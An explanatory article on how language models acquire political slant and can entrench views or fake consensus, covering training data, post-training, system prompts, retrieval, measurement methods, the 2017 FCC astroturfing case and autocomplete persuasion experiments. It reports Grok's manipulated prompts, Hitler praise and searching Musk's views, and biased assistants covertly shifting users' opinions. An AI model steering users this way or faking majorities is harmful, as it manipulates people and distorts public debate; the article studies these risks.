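# How Language Models Can Entrench Viewpoints and Simulate Majority Opinion

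## What entrenching a viewpoint and simulating a majority mean

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict, and so produce, text. People use chatbots such as ChatGPT, which run on language models, to look things up, draft letters and think through public questions, so the models have some influence over opinion. A model's answers may have a slant, meaning they consistently favour one side of a disputed question. Entrenchment occurs when the favoured view becomes more common or harder to dislodge because the model keeps reproducing it. A model can also help create synthetic consensus, the false appearance that many independent people agree, by misreporting what a population thinks or by writing in the voices of people who do not exist. Entrenchment and synthetic consensus can both happen by design or by accident.

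### How a model comes to write what it writes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet and filter it. They then pre-train the model for weeks or months on billions or trillions of examples. At each point in the text, the model predicts the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). When the prediction is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model. After enough training, the model can plausibly continue almost any passage.

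Post-training turns a program that continues passages into a useful assistant by shaping how it answers, often using human or automated ratings. In one common method, people judge the model's outputs, and training rewards the kind they prefer and penalises the kind they do not. The model can pick up the raters' tastes this way, on politics as well as on tone.

A system prompt, which comes later still, is a set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before the user's message, such as to stay polite or to discuss only the company's products. It leaves the model itself unchanged and affects only the conversations that include it. The company that writes it may not be the one that trained the model, since many firms build their chatbots on another company's model.

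A single model can word the same argument in thousands of ways. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A different pick early in a sentence changes which words are likely to follow, so repeating the same request produces different texts.

Language models' answers may vary much less in their ideas than in their wording. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the 750 answers compared time to a river. They were responding to *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), in which Jiang and colleagues reported that different companies' models converge on very similar answers even to open-ended requests. In that study, the 50 most similar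 answers to a query came from about eight different models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues object to the similarity threshold used to show convergence, since between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas still passed it just by answering the same request. They also found a long tail of rarer images, and rewording the request reliably raised the measured variety. They do not dispute that the answers concentrate on the river, which appeared even more often (90.2%) in the responses that Jiang's group shared with them. Neither group put the question to a matched set of people, so nobody yet knows how much narrower the models' range of ideas is than that of a human crowd.

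### Favoured, factual, widely held

A model's output can favour a claim, make it look factual, and make it look widely held. Discussions of this subject often conflate these three effects. In a hypothetical case, a town proposes a rule closing its main street to cars, and a resident asks a chatbot whether to support it. The chatbot advises against it and adds, "Most residents oppose the rule." The resident will probably conclude that the rule is a bad idea, that somebody has counted residents' views, and that the neighbours are against it.

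Any one of those conclusions can be false while the other two are true:

- A careful survey did find a majority against, but the closure would in fact leave nearly everyone better off. The count and the majority are real, and the advice is wrong.
- The rule is a bad one and most residents do oppose it, but nobody ever ran a survey. The model produced the sentence because sentences like it are common in writing about street closures. The resident now holds a true belief with no evidence under it.
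- The rule is a bad one and a survey exists, but it covered only shopkeepers, and residents at large are in favour. The advice is sound and somebody did count, yet the majority is imaginary.

Each error also needs its own check. Establishing a slant takes many questions, preferably with the sides swapped, because one reply cannot show a steady tendency. Checking whether a claim deserves to be presented as fact requires tracing it to a source. Checking a claim about a majority requires counting people, and the count is meaningful only if each voice reflects a separate person's own judgement, a condition called independence. Five hundred letters from one author do not meet that condition, even if they all look different.

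In practice, the three reinforce one another. A precise-looking figure makes a majority more believable, and a majority makes advice more persuasive through social proof, the tendency to treat others' apparent agreement as a reason to agree.

### Who acts

The sentence about the residents could reach the reader in several ways. The developer may have chosen training text critical of street closures, or raters who dislike them. A company that deploys the model may have written a system prompt telling it to argue for drivers. A covert campaign may have used a model to fill the local forum with complaints from invented residents. In that case, the invented residents conceal the operator, the person or organisation that controls a set of accounts, messages or model outputs. In the most automated version, an AI swarm, the accounts also coordinate with one another.

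An ordinary user can also simulate a majority without meaning to deceive anyone. Someone who dislikes a local rule asks a chatbot for help with a letter to the council, the draft says that most residents oppose the rule, and the user signs it. If 500 people do the same, the council receives 500 letters from real residents who mean what they signed, but the claim about the majority came from one source and nobody checked it.

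A viewpoint may also become entrenched without anyone intending it. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) describes how this could work. Training to predict the next word favours common continuations over rare ones, so a model's output leans towards whatever was already frequent. People who write and think with the model pick up those patterns and bring them back into public discourse. The review cites falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing as a sign that this loop has started, though a narrowing of style does not prove a narrowing of opinion.

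Intent affects both who is to blame and which remedy makes sense. Retraining a model won't stop a covert campaign, for example, and a biased set of raters will still skew a model after fake accounts are banned. Readers usually can't tell whether the influence is intentional, because the text may be identical either way.

### The warnings of 2021

Researchers described both concerns before ChatGPT existed. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued that even a very large collection of web text doesn't necessarily represent everyone, because at every step of its creation, the people most likely to hold dominant views are also the most likely to be included. Internet access is uneven, so younger people and people in developed countries write a disproportionate share of the text. The training text for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, came from pages that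 Reddit users had linked to, and a 2016 survey found that 67% of US Reddit users were men and 64% were between 18 and 29. People who feel unwelcome on large sites set up their own, which attract fewer links and so are less likely to be collected. Filtering then removes more text. One well-known dataset excluded every page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, which also reduced the number of pages by and for LGBTQ people.

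"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also describes a risk called "value-lock". Social movements change norms partly by changing language, but a model trained on older text keeps the older norms in circulation.

This argument is mainly about training data. The Reddit figures show who was writing, and their opinions have to be inferred from that. The case for value-lock also relied on the cost of retraining large models often enough to keep up. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* weakens that part of the case, since it describes developers keeping models current through repeated fine-tuning and access to databases of recent facts, without repeating pre-training. It is less clear that such updates refresh norms as well as facts.

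Later the same year, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), most of them at the AI company DeepMind, listed 21 risks in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Under the heading "Majority view ≠ facts", they warned that a model may present a common opinion as true and so further marginalize minority views. This can happen because models assign higher probability to accounts that are prominent in the training text, whether or not those accounts are correct. Earlier tests of OpenAI's GPT-3 had shown a crude form of this problem, in which the model often gave a common name such as "America" when the right answer was a little-mentioned place in Namibia.

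Weidinger and colleagues also suggested that false "majority opinions" were arguably the biggest disinformation risk from language models. They distinguished disinformation, which someone creates in order to mislead, from misinformation, which is false without any intent to mislead. They had less evidence for the risk of false majorities than for the frequency problem. They classed cheaper disinformation as an anticipated risk, not an observed one, and their main example of a false majority, a US public consultation in 2017, did not involve modern language models.

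### Astroturfing before language models: the 2017 net neutrality docket

Astroturfing is an organised campaign that its organisers present as spontaneous public support. The name comes from AstroTurf, an artificial grass, and is a pun on fake "grassroots" support. One of the best-documented cases occurred in 2017, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US communications regulator, invited public comments on its proposal to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, which it is supposed to take into account.

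In May 2021, the office of the New York Attorney General, Letitia James, reported that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, summarised the investigation's results for the Associated Press. An industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal and half a million fake letters to Congress. Slightly more fake comments supported the rules. A 19-year-old in California submitted over 7.7 million of these, and the investigators could not trace the source of another 1.6 million.

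The industry campaign worked through lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. The legal news site Law & Crime reported that the plan was to find supporters mostly through websites that offered rewards, such as discounted children's films, in return for personal information, and that also invited visitors to join the campaign. Instead, the firms copied names and addresses they already held and reported that those people had agreed to join. One firm used details stolen in a data breach. One comment urging repeal used the name of a New York man who had died seven years earlier.

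According to the campaign's internal documents, the organisers wanted the comments to give the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for repeal. Pai already favoured repeal and didn't need persuading, so the comments were meant to make the decision look popular.

James's office found no evidence that the broadband companies or their lobbying firm knew directly of the fraud, and concluded that they had not broken New York law. It did criticise them for ignoring warning signs. Three lead generators agreed to pay a total of $4.4 million. On that evidence, the people who paid for the appearance of a majority were not the ones who faked it. This is one reason it can be hard to establish who was responsible, even after an investigation with legal powers.

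Much of the text was easy to spot. The news site Quartz described one statement that appeared word for word more than 800,000 times. The Pew Research Center's *Public Comments to the Federal Communications Commission About Net Neutrality* (2017) reports at least five occasions when more than 24,000 identical comments arrived in the same second. Another group of 1.3 million comments was harder to find because each comment was worded differently. The data scientist Jeff Kao showed that they all followed one template with around 20 places where synonyms could be swapped. Three options in each place would allow about 3.5 billion versions (3 to the power of 20). Kao also found about 100,000 templated comments in favor of keeping the net neutrality rules.

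However, repetition does not prove fraud. The Technology Policy Institute's *Public Comments in the World of Massively Multiplayer Regulatory Proceedings* (2020) points out that even a fill-in-the-blanks comment may be legitimate if a real person chose the words and signed a real name. Interest groups have long handed out form letters, and many people send them because they agree with them.

This matters for the most quoted figure about the docket. Kao removed duplicates and templated clusters, leaving about 800,000 comments. Singel (2018), in *Filtering Out the Bots*, analysed these, and 99.7% favoured keeping the rules, according to *#NetNeutrality*, a notice from Stanford CIS, where Singel was a fellow. Education Week (2018) noted that Singel had opposed the repeal and also accepted that not every repeated comment was fake. The larger problem is that the filter presumably removed many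 comments from real people who signed a form letter. Subtracting the Attorney General's 18 million from the 22 million leaves roughly four million comments that investigators did not count as fake, about five times as many as Kao kept. People who compose their own comments to a regulator are also not a random sample of the country, so the 99.7% is weak evidence about Americans in general, though it is good evidence about those who wrote in their own words.

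In *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming*, an essay from the same month as the Attorney General's report, Farrell and Schneier observed that investigators had caught the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI was making it possible to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale. A language model doesn't need a template with 20 slots, because it can vary the whole text, including the order of the points and the writer's apparent circumstances. A search for repeated phrases would then find little, though a comparison of the arguments might still show that the comments repeat the same few.

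## How a viewpoint gets into a model's answers

A slant can enter a model's answers through the text the model trains on, its post-training, the system prompt, or any documents the software looks up while answering. Different people control each of these, and outsiders can inspect some of them much more easily than others.

### Training text

Developers choose what a model trains on, but they write very little of it, so anyone who publishes large amounts of freely available text online has some influence over what models learn. That includes governments that own or direct news outlets.

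Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this influence for China. They searched CulturaX, an open training dataset that comes largely from web crawls, for long runs of words shared with two sets of texts. One was about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and the other was about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political doctrine. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX (1.64%) matched, roughly 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the rate ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of this text.

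To test whether such text changes a model's answers, the group took Llama 2 13B, a small open model with little Chinese in its training data, and continued its pre-training on Chinese documents, followed by ordinary English post-training. A version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the more pro-government answer almost 80% of the time in comparisons with the original. When the researchers asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model agreed that it is, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Unscripted state news and general Chinese web text also made answers more pro-government, but to a lesser extent.

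The evidence about commercial models is more indirect because companies don't publish their training data. When given the first ten words of a distinctive state-media phrase, the commercial models completed it 3% to 10% of the time, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the Chinese web. Another test covered 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their main language. Where the press was less free, models tended to describe the government more favourably in that language than in English. Waight and colleagues accept that each result has other possible explanations. For example, Chinese writing about China might be warmer than English writing even without state control. The Llama experiment shows that the mechanism works, but it doesn't measure how strong the effect is in a large commercial model.

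Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) found in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* that state media made up only 0.19% of English web pages in 2025. That figure includes both outlets under government editorial control and independent public broadcasters. The controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, but the late jump happened mainly because independent broadcasters had started blocking crawlers. State media is a greater worry in languages with little text online. It supplied 17.8% of Uyghur pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and most of those came from controlled outlets.

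Outsiders rarely learn what a developer has added or removed. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) is an exception, describing how Russian state propaganda was filtered out of a model's training data. It argues that Russian law punishes dissent on subjects such as LGBT rights, so the Russian web makes one view look far more common than it may be. The filtering is also a decision about viewpoints, but readers can examine and dispute it.

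Training text can also favor one political side without any government involvement. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the datasets behind three open models. Only about 5% of the pre-training documents had a political leaning, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 6.3. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the data correlated strongly with the stances in the models' answers (r = 0.88). This match was already present in most base models, which have only been through pre-training. However, eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation can't show that the data caused the answers.

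### Post-training

Post-training gives developers more direct control, since they pick the example answers, the raters and the rules the raters follow. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven base models with their chat versions to look for the effect of post-training. Each model read short scenarios, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft in its own airspace, and chose which country had acted more justifiably. The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China, but the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China after post-training, and three of the four Chinese models moved towards it.

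Six out of seven is weak evidence, because a split at least that uneven would occur one time in eight if each direction were a coin toss. Taking the size of the shifts into account gives stronger support (p = 0.032), but Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly pro-China.

Both pre-training and post-training can introduce a slant, and how much each contributes seems to depend on the company and the subject. Bladon and Bent probably go too far in concluding that geopolitical bias originates in post-training and not in the pre-training data. In the Llama experiment, the added pre-training text shifted the answers, and the shift survived a round of normal post-training. Ceron and colleagues found political leanings in base models too, although they measured stances on policy issues such as welfare and migration, not which country a model sides with. Bladon and Bent also allow that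 base models may have preferences that multiple-choice questions don't reveal.

Post-training can also exaggerate an unnoticed imbalance in the training data. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, give different majority answers. They built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in 10-point steps, and trained three small open models on them. On questions covered in training, the models favored the more common viewpoint more strongly than the data did. For example, if 70% of the examples followed one group, the model sided with that group more than 70% of the time (counting only answers that matched one group or the other). The preference also carried over, more weakly, to questions outside the training set. Letting the models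 reason before answering brought their answers closer to the original mixture.

Some of these preferences were hard to undo. A second round of training on example answers, split evenly between the groups, brought the models back to balance whatever their starting point. But a balanced round of training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers changed them little. A firm that builds on another company's model therefore can't assume that balanced data will remove an inherited slant.

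Anyone can run a comparison like Bladon and Bent's if the developer releases both versions of a model, but many developers release only the finished one, or neither. Public documentation doesn't always explain the training either. *DeepSeek for healthcare* attributes the pro-state answers of DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to post-training, and notes that neither the technical report nor any other public document described that stage.

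### The system prompt

The company that runs a chatbot can change the chatbot's system prompt at any time without retraining the model. Users usually can't see the prompt. The best-documented cases involve Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, according to PolitiFact, users discovered that someone had manipulated Grok so that it would not name Musk when asked who spreads misinformation. On 14 May, a change to the prompt led Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa unprompted. In a statement reproduced by IT-Online, xAI called the change unauthorised and a violation of its "internal policies and core values". The company also began publishing Grok's prompts.

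In July, xAI deliberately changed the prompt after Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media". *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that the new instructions told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. They also told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could substantiate. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler. The Decoder reported that xAI apologised, removed the instructions and said that an outdated one had been included by mistake.

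The *New York Times* then reran the old prompts to see how each had affected Grok's answers. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the test used 41 political questions from NORC, a survey organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the newspaper passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which runs without xAI's editorial instructions, gave much more neutral answers to the same questions. This suggests that the prompt was the main cause of the rightward shift, but the leftward shifts suggest that a few sentences of instruction are an imprecise way to set a model's politics.

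This test was possible because reporters had the old prompts. With most chatbots, outsiders can notice that the answers have changed but can only guess why.

### Documents retrieved while answering

Many chatbots search the web or a database before they reply. The software adds the passages it finds to the prompt, and the model draws on them. The company that runs the search and the people who wrote the pages therefore share control over this material. Some of those writers publish in the hope that models will use their text. Answers often include links to sources, but users can't see which pages the search left out.

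Li and colleagues tested how much the source of retrieved text affects a model's answers, using 720 questions about 251 disputed territories. They asked four older models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, which country each territory belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. When the software retrieved only state media from the country whose language the question was in, such as Russian outlets for a question in Russian, the answers moved towards that country's claim. The shift was largest when the articles were ones the country publishes in English for foreign readers. The researchers couldn't tell whether those articles are more one-sided or the models follow English text more readily.

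Retrieval can also bring the owner's opinions into a model's answers when nobody has asked for them. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 was searching for Musk's views before answering contested questions, such as one on US immigration policy. The Decoder reported that the system prompt contained no instruction to do so. According to xAI's explanation, quoted by Willison (2025), the model reasoned that it had no opinions of its own but that xAI had made it, so it looked up what the company or Musk might have said. In response, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from independent analysis.

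### What governments require

The United States has so far used its purchasing power to address political bias in language models. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" in the models that federal agencies buy. The White House budget office (OMB) issued instructions for applying these principles that December. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires any new order for a language model to include contract terms on both. The memo also directs vendors to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*, and directs agencies to revisit existing contracts, according to GovExec (2025).

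Agencies were still working out the details in late 2026. The Department of Energy implemented the memo in May with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026). The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, was revising its draft contract terms in August. In October the Pentagon issued guidance to its acquisition leaders (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). None of this directly governs the chatbots the public uses, but a company may prefer to train one model for all its customers, and the government's terms could then affect everyone's answers.

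China's interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require providers of services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". The effect is easiest to see in the questions that Chinese models won't answer. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* gives refusal rates for 145 politically sensitive items in Chinese. Baichuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models tested, all now old, refused between zero and 2.8% of the time. The range among the Chinese models suggests that companies under the same rules have made quite different choices. Users can see a refusal, but a fluent answer that leaves out criticism gives them no sign that anything is missing.

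### How researchers measure slant

One way to measure slant is to give a model the same survey questions as the public and compare the answers. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) does this with questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. It compares the answers to each question using the Wasserstein distance, the smallest amount of shifting that would turn one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by two steps on the scale counts twice as much as moving them by one. The score for each question is 1 minus the ratio of this distance to the number of steps on the scale, and the overall score is the average over all the questions. A score of 1 means the model's answers have exactly the same distribution as the public's.

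Take a question with four ordered answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". Suppose the public splits 30/30/25/15% and the model, over many attempts, splits 5/85/8/2%. The distance comes from adding up the gaps between the running totals:

| | First answer | First two | First three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 30% | 60% | 85% | 100% |
| Model | 5% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
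| Gap | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0 |

The gaps add up to 0.68. Four answers have three steps between them, so the score is 1 − 0.68/3, or 0.77.

A score of 0.77 doesn't show whether the model leans towards support or opposition. In this example it hardly leans at all. If the answers are numbered from 1 to 4, the public's average is 2.25 and the model's is 2.07. Most of the distance arises because the model gives nearly the same answer every time, while people disagree. A program that picked one of the four answers at random would score 0.92 on this question without representing anyone's opinion. The score is better suited to measuring how well a model reflects the spread of views in a population than to finding out which side the model favours. Reflecting that spread also matters when researchers use models in place of survey respondents.

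Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the answers may depend on the wording of the question or on the requirement to pick an option, as Röttger and colleagues pointed out in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024). Bladon and Bent encountered both problems. They asked about each scenario twice, once about which country had acted *more* justifiably and once about which had acted *less* justifiably. A model with a real preference should choose the other country the second time. Only 31 of their 79 scenarios passed this check in at least 70% of the combinations of model and language, and the main analysis uses only those. They also recorded how much probability each model gave to the permitted answers. For Mistral's chat model in English it was 9%, so without that restriction the model would usually have written something else.

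Forcing a short answer distorts the result in some cases but not others. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name things in a single word, then repeated the questions without the limit. Oak was the most common tree both times. Picasso was the most common one-word answer for a painter, but the longer replies most often named Vincent van Gogh first. Political questions give a model many more reasons to qualify its answer than these harmless ones do.

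Researchers can reduce the wording problem by asking the same thing in many ways. Ceron and colleagues gave their models 72 versions of each political statement, including paraphrases and reversals, and collected 30 answers to each version, for a total of 2,160 per statement. A model's stance is near 1 or −1 if its answers consistently favor one side, and near zero if they keep switching between sides.

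Another approach is to have people judge answers the model writes freely. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 open-ended questions about Chinese politics in English and Chinese. Nine research assistants then compared pairs of unlabelled answers, translated into the same language. They judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the Chinese government 75.3% of the time. For questions that weren't about China, their choices were no better than chance. The pattern also appeared with questions that real users had put to ChatGPT, though a language model judged those answers. So the slant persists even when the model can qualify its answer. But the comparison shows only that one language produces more favourable answers than the other, and neither set is a neutral baseline. Ratings by ordinary users would show how slanted an answer seems to them, but would partly reflect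 their own politics.

AI companies have developed their own tests of even-handedness. Anthropic's "Paired Prompts" method, from 2025, sends a model matching requests from opposite political sides, such as requests for essays for and against a policy, and compares the quality of the help each gets. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which uses the method to test a training technique, describes it as covering 60 broad categories and nine types of task. OpenAI also published an evaluation in 2025. These tests are closer than survey questions to how people use chatbots, and they can detect when a model argues more forcefully for one side than the other. They can't show whether either essay is accurate. A company that writes the prompts, sets the grading and publishes the score also has an interest in the result, and the OMB's disclosure rule adds a commercial reason to score well.

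### The dispute over neutrality

Each of these measurements is based on a different idea of what an unslanted model would do. For an even-handedness test, it would treat both sides alike, and for the survey-matching score, its answers would be distributed like the public's. Other people want a model to follow the evidence, even if that regularly favours one side.

Equal treatment doesn't require anyone to decide who is right, but an average can hide partisan answers on individual topics. On the score that Liu and colleagues use, a model counts as balanced if it sides with Democrats as often as with Republicans. It could do that by firmly backing one party on abortion and the other on taxes, and a user who asked only about abortion would still get a partisan answer. Researchers therefore need to report results by topic. In July 2025, for example, Grok's answers moved one way on economic questions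 and the other way on social questions.

Equal treatment can also conflict with accuracy. In the experiment on disputed territories, Li and colleagues tried retrieving state media from all the claimant countries together. The models' answers were more consistent across languages than with only one country's outlets per question, but they agreed least often with Wikipedia, the study's measure of factual accuracy. Although Wikipedia is a debatable standard for border disputes, the result shows that giving a model every side's state media doesn't necessarily make its answers more accurate.

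An American model with users in 100 countries can't match public opinion in all of them at once. Where the law punishes some opinions, even a model that accurately matched what people say would reproduce the effects of censorship. On questions of fact, the majority may be wrong, which concerned Weidinger and colleagues in 2021.

Following the evidence avoids that problem, but someone has to judge the evidence, and many political questions depend on values, which evidence can't settle. Even factual questions can be difficult. In the *New York Times* test, reporters asked Grok whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. The May 2025 version declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Grok told a user on X that right-wing violence "tends to be more deadly", which several studies support, and Musk promised to fix the response. The July version replied that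 the left was associated with more violent incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so the June and July answers don't strictly contradict each other. A better reply would have given both counts with their sources, though it would not have satisfied people who wanted a verdict or who thought any verdict was biased.

A sensible standard probably depends on the question. Evidence should settle factual claims, equal treatment suits disputes about values, and surveys are the right source for what people think. Many questions involve all three, such as whether to close a main street to cars.

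The American contract rules require models to be both truth-seeking and neutral. A model must put accuracy and scientific inquiry first and must not favour "ideological dogmas". This leaves unclear what a vendor should do when one side regards an accurate answer as dogma. In August 2026, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other groups asked the General Services Administration to drop the requirements from its draft terms, which EPIC (2026) called "ill-defined".

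## How a model's slant spreads to users and back into training data

A model's slant can spread when people pick up its wording or views and repeat them. What they publish reaches other readers, and developers may later collect some of it to train new models. Nobody seems to have traced an opinion through this whole loop, but researchers have tested several parts of it. The best evidence is about the first step, where a model changes what its user writes and thinks.

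### Writing with a slanted assistant

Autocomplete can argue for a view less conspicuously than a chatbot, because its suggestions appear inside the user's own sentences. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. A third of them wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant built on GPT-3. For half of these participants, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue that social media is good, and for the other half, that it is bad. When a participant paused, the assistant suggested a continuation. The participant could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing.

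Independent judges then rated the posts sentence by sentence. In posts written without help, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good for society and 38% that it is bad. People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured. Their opinions also shifted, but less. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Each assistant shifted opinions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a small effect.

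On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant. The fastest writers followed the assistant most, but it also influenced people who spent four to six minutes on the five required sentences, so haste doesn't fully explain the effect. Few participants noticed the slant; 10% of those who already agreed with the assistant said its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 30% of those who disagreed.

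This experiment had no reliable record of what participants thought beforehand. The researchers asked them at the end to recall their earlier opinions, and the assistants had apparently influenced those answers too. Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2023 study, addressed this problem in two experiments with 2,582 participants, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the experiments in detail.

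In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. Another got autocomplete suggestions of about 24 words at a time from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing. A third group wrote without autocomplete after reading a list of the model's arguments. On a scale from 1 to 5, the autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the model's position than the group without help, or about a quarter of the distance from "not sure" to a definite yes. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

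In the second experiment, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now running on GPT-4, took a liberal or conservative position depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while people who wrote without help did not.

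Most participants again missed the bias. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced". The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as quoted in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

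### Why the suggestions change opinions

The suggestions may have shifted people's views partly by giving them arguments they hadn't thought of, but the same arguments had less effect as a list. In the 2023 experiment, the posts also leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, whereas Jakesch and colleagues would expect good arguments to win people over gradually. People may also defer to an assistant they see as an authority. Few participants in that experiment thought the assistant lacked expertise, even when it disagreed with them, but their comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to go along with it.

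Other explanations concern the act of writing. People may work out what they think partly from what they have just written, which psychologists call self-perception. They may adjust the opinion they report so that it doesn't contradict their essay (cognitive dissonance). Or one side's arguments may be fresher in their minds when they take the survey (biased scanning). Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to separate these mechanisms.

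The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of participants in the first 2026 experiment who accepted no suggestions. Biased scanning explains this most easily, since they had still seen the suggestions. But they may also have written more one-sided essays in their own words, in which case the other two mechanisms could apply. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

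Each of the three mechanisms could explain why warnings failed. A warning helps people judge a claim they have read, but it may do little about an opinion they have already put into their own words, or about which arguments come to mind first. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared next to each suggestion. Naaman writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, which seems a sensible precaution, though the experiments didn't test it.

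The results probably overstate what an ordinary writing assistant does in one sitting. The researchers made the assistants biased on purpose, and in 2023, judges found that 86% of the complete sentences the assistants suggested took the intended side. Commercial products are rarely so consistent. Both teams also measured opinions soon after the writing task, so the shift may have faded within days. But many people use these tools every day for years, and nobody knows whether the effects add up. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election. That is true if the election is close, but the experiments measured survey answers, not votes.

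People also defer to AI in tasks that don't involve writing. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer in about a third of the cases where the AI disagreed, and almost never where it agreed. Working with the AI also made their own judgements more biased. But a quick judgement about faces is much easier to change than a settled political opinion.

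### Whether people become more alike

If millions of people accept help from the same few models, their writing could become more alike. Sourati and colleagues review several signs of this, including falling stylistic variety on Reddit and in scientific writing. In one study they cite, college application essays written by models resembled those of affluent applicants and varied less within each social group. Parikh cites a study in which writers who had help from GPT-4 produced stories that were better but more similar.

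Researchers disagree about how uniform the models themselves are, partly because of the similarity measure that Schaeffer and colleagues criticised. Parikh avoids that measure by counting exact matches between one-word answers. Asked to "pick a word", the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh had people's answers for 20 of the categories, such as vegetables and tools, and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of them. This result is fairly clear, but it doesn't show whether models offer a narrow range of political opinions.

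The same data cast doubt on Sourati and colleagues' view that much of the uniformity comes from next-word prediction, which favours whatever is common in the training text. The models' most frequent answer was also the most common word in general text in only 14 of 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. In three open models with published intermediate versions, the largest shift towards the shared answers came during training on example replies. If post-training causes most of the narrowing, developers could reduce it without collecting different text.

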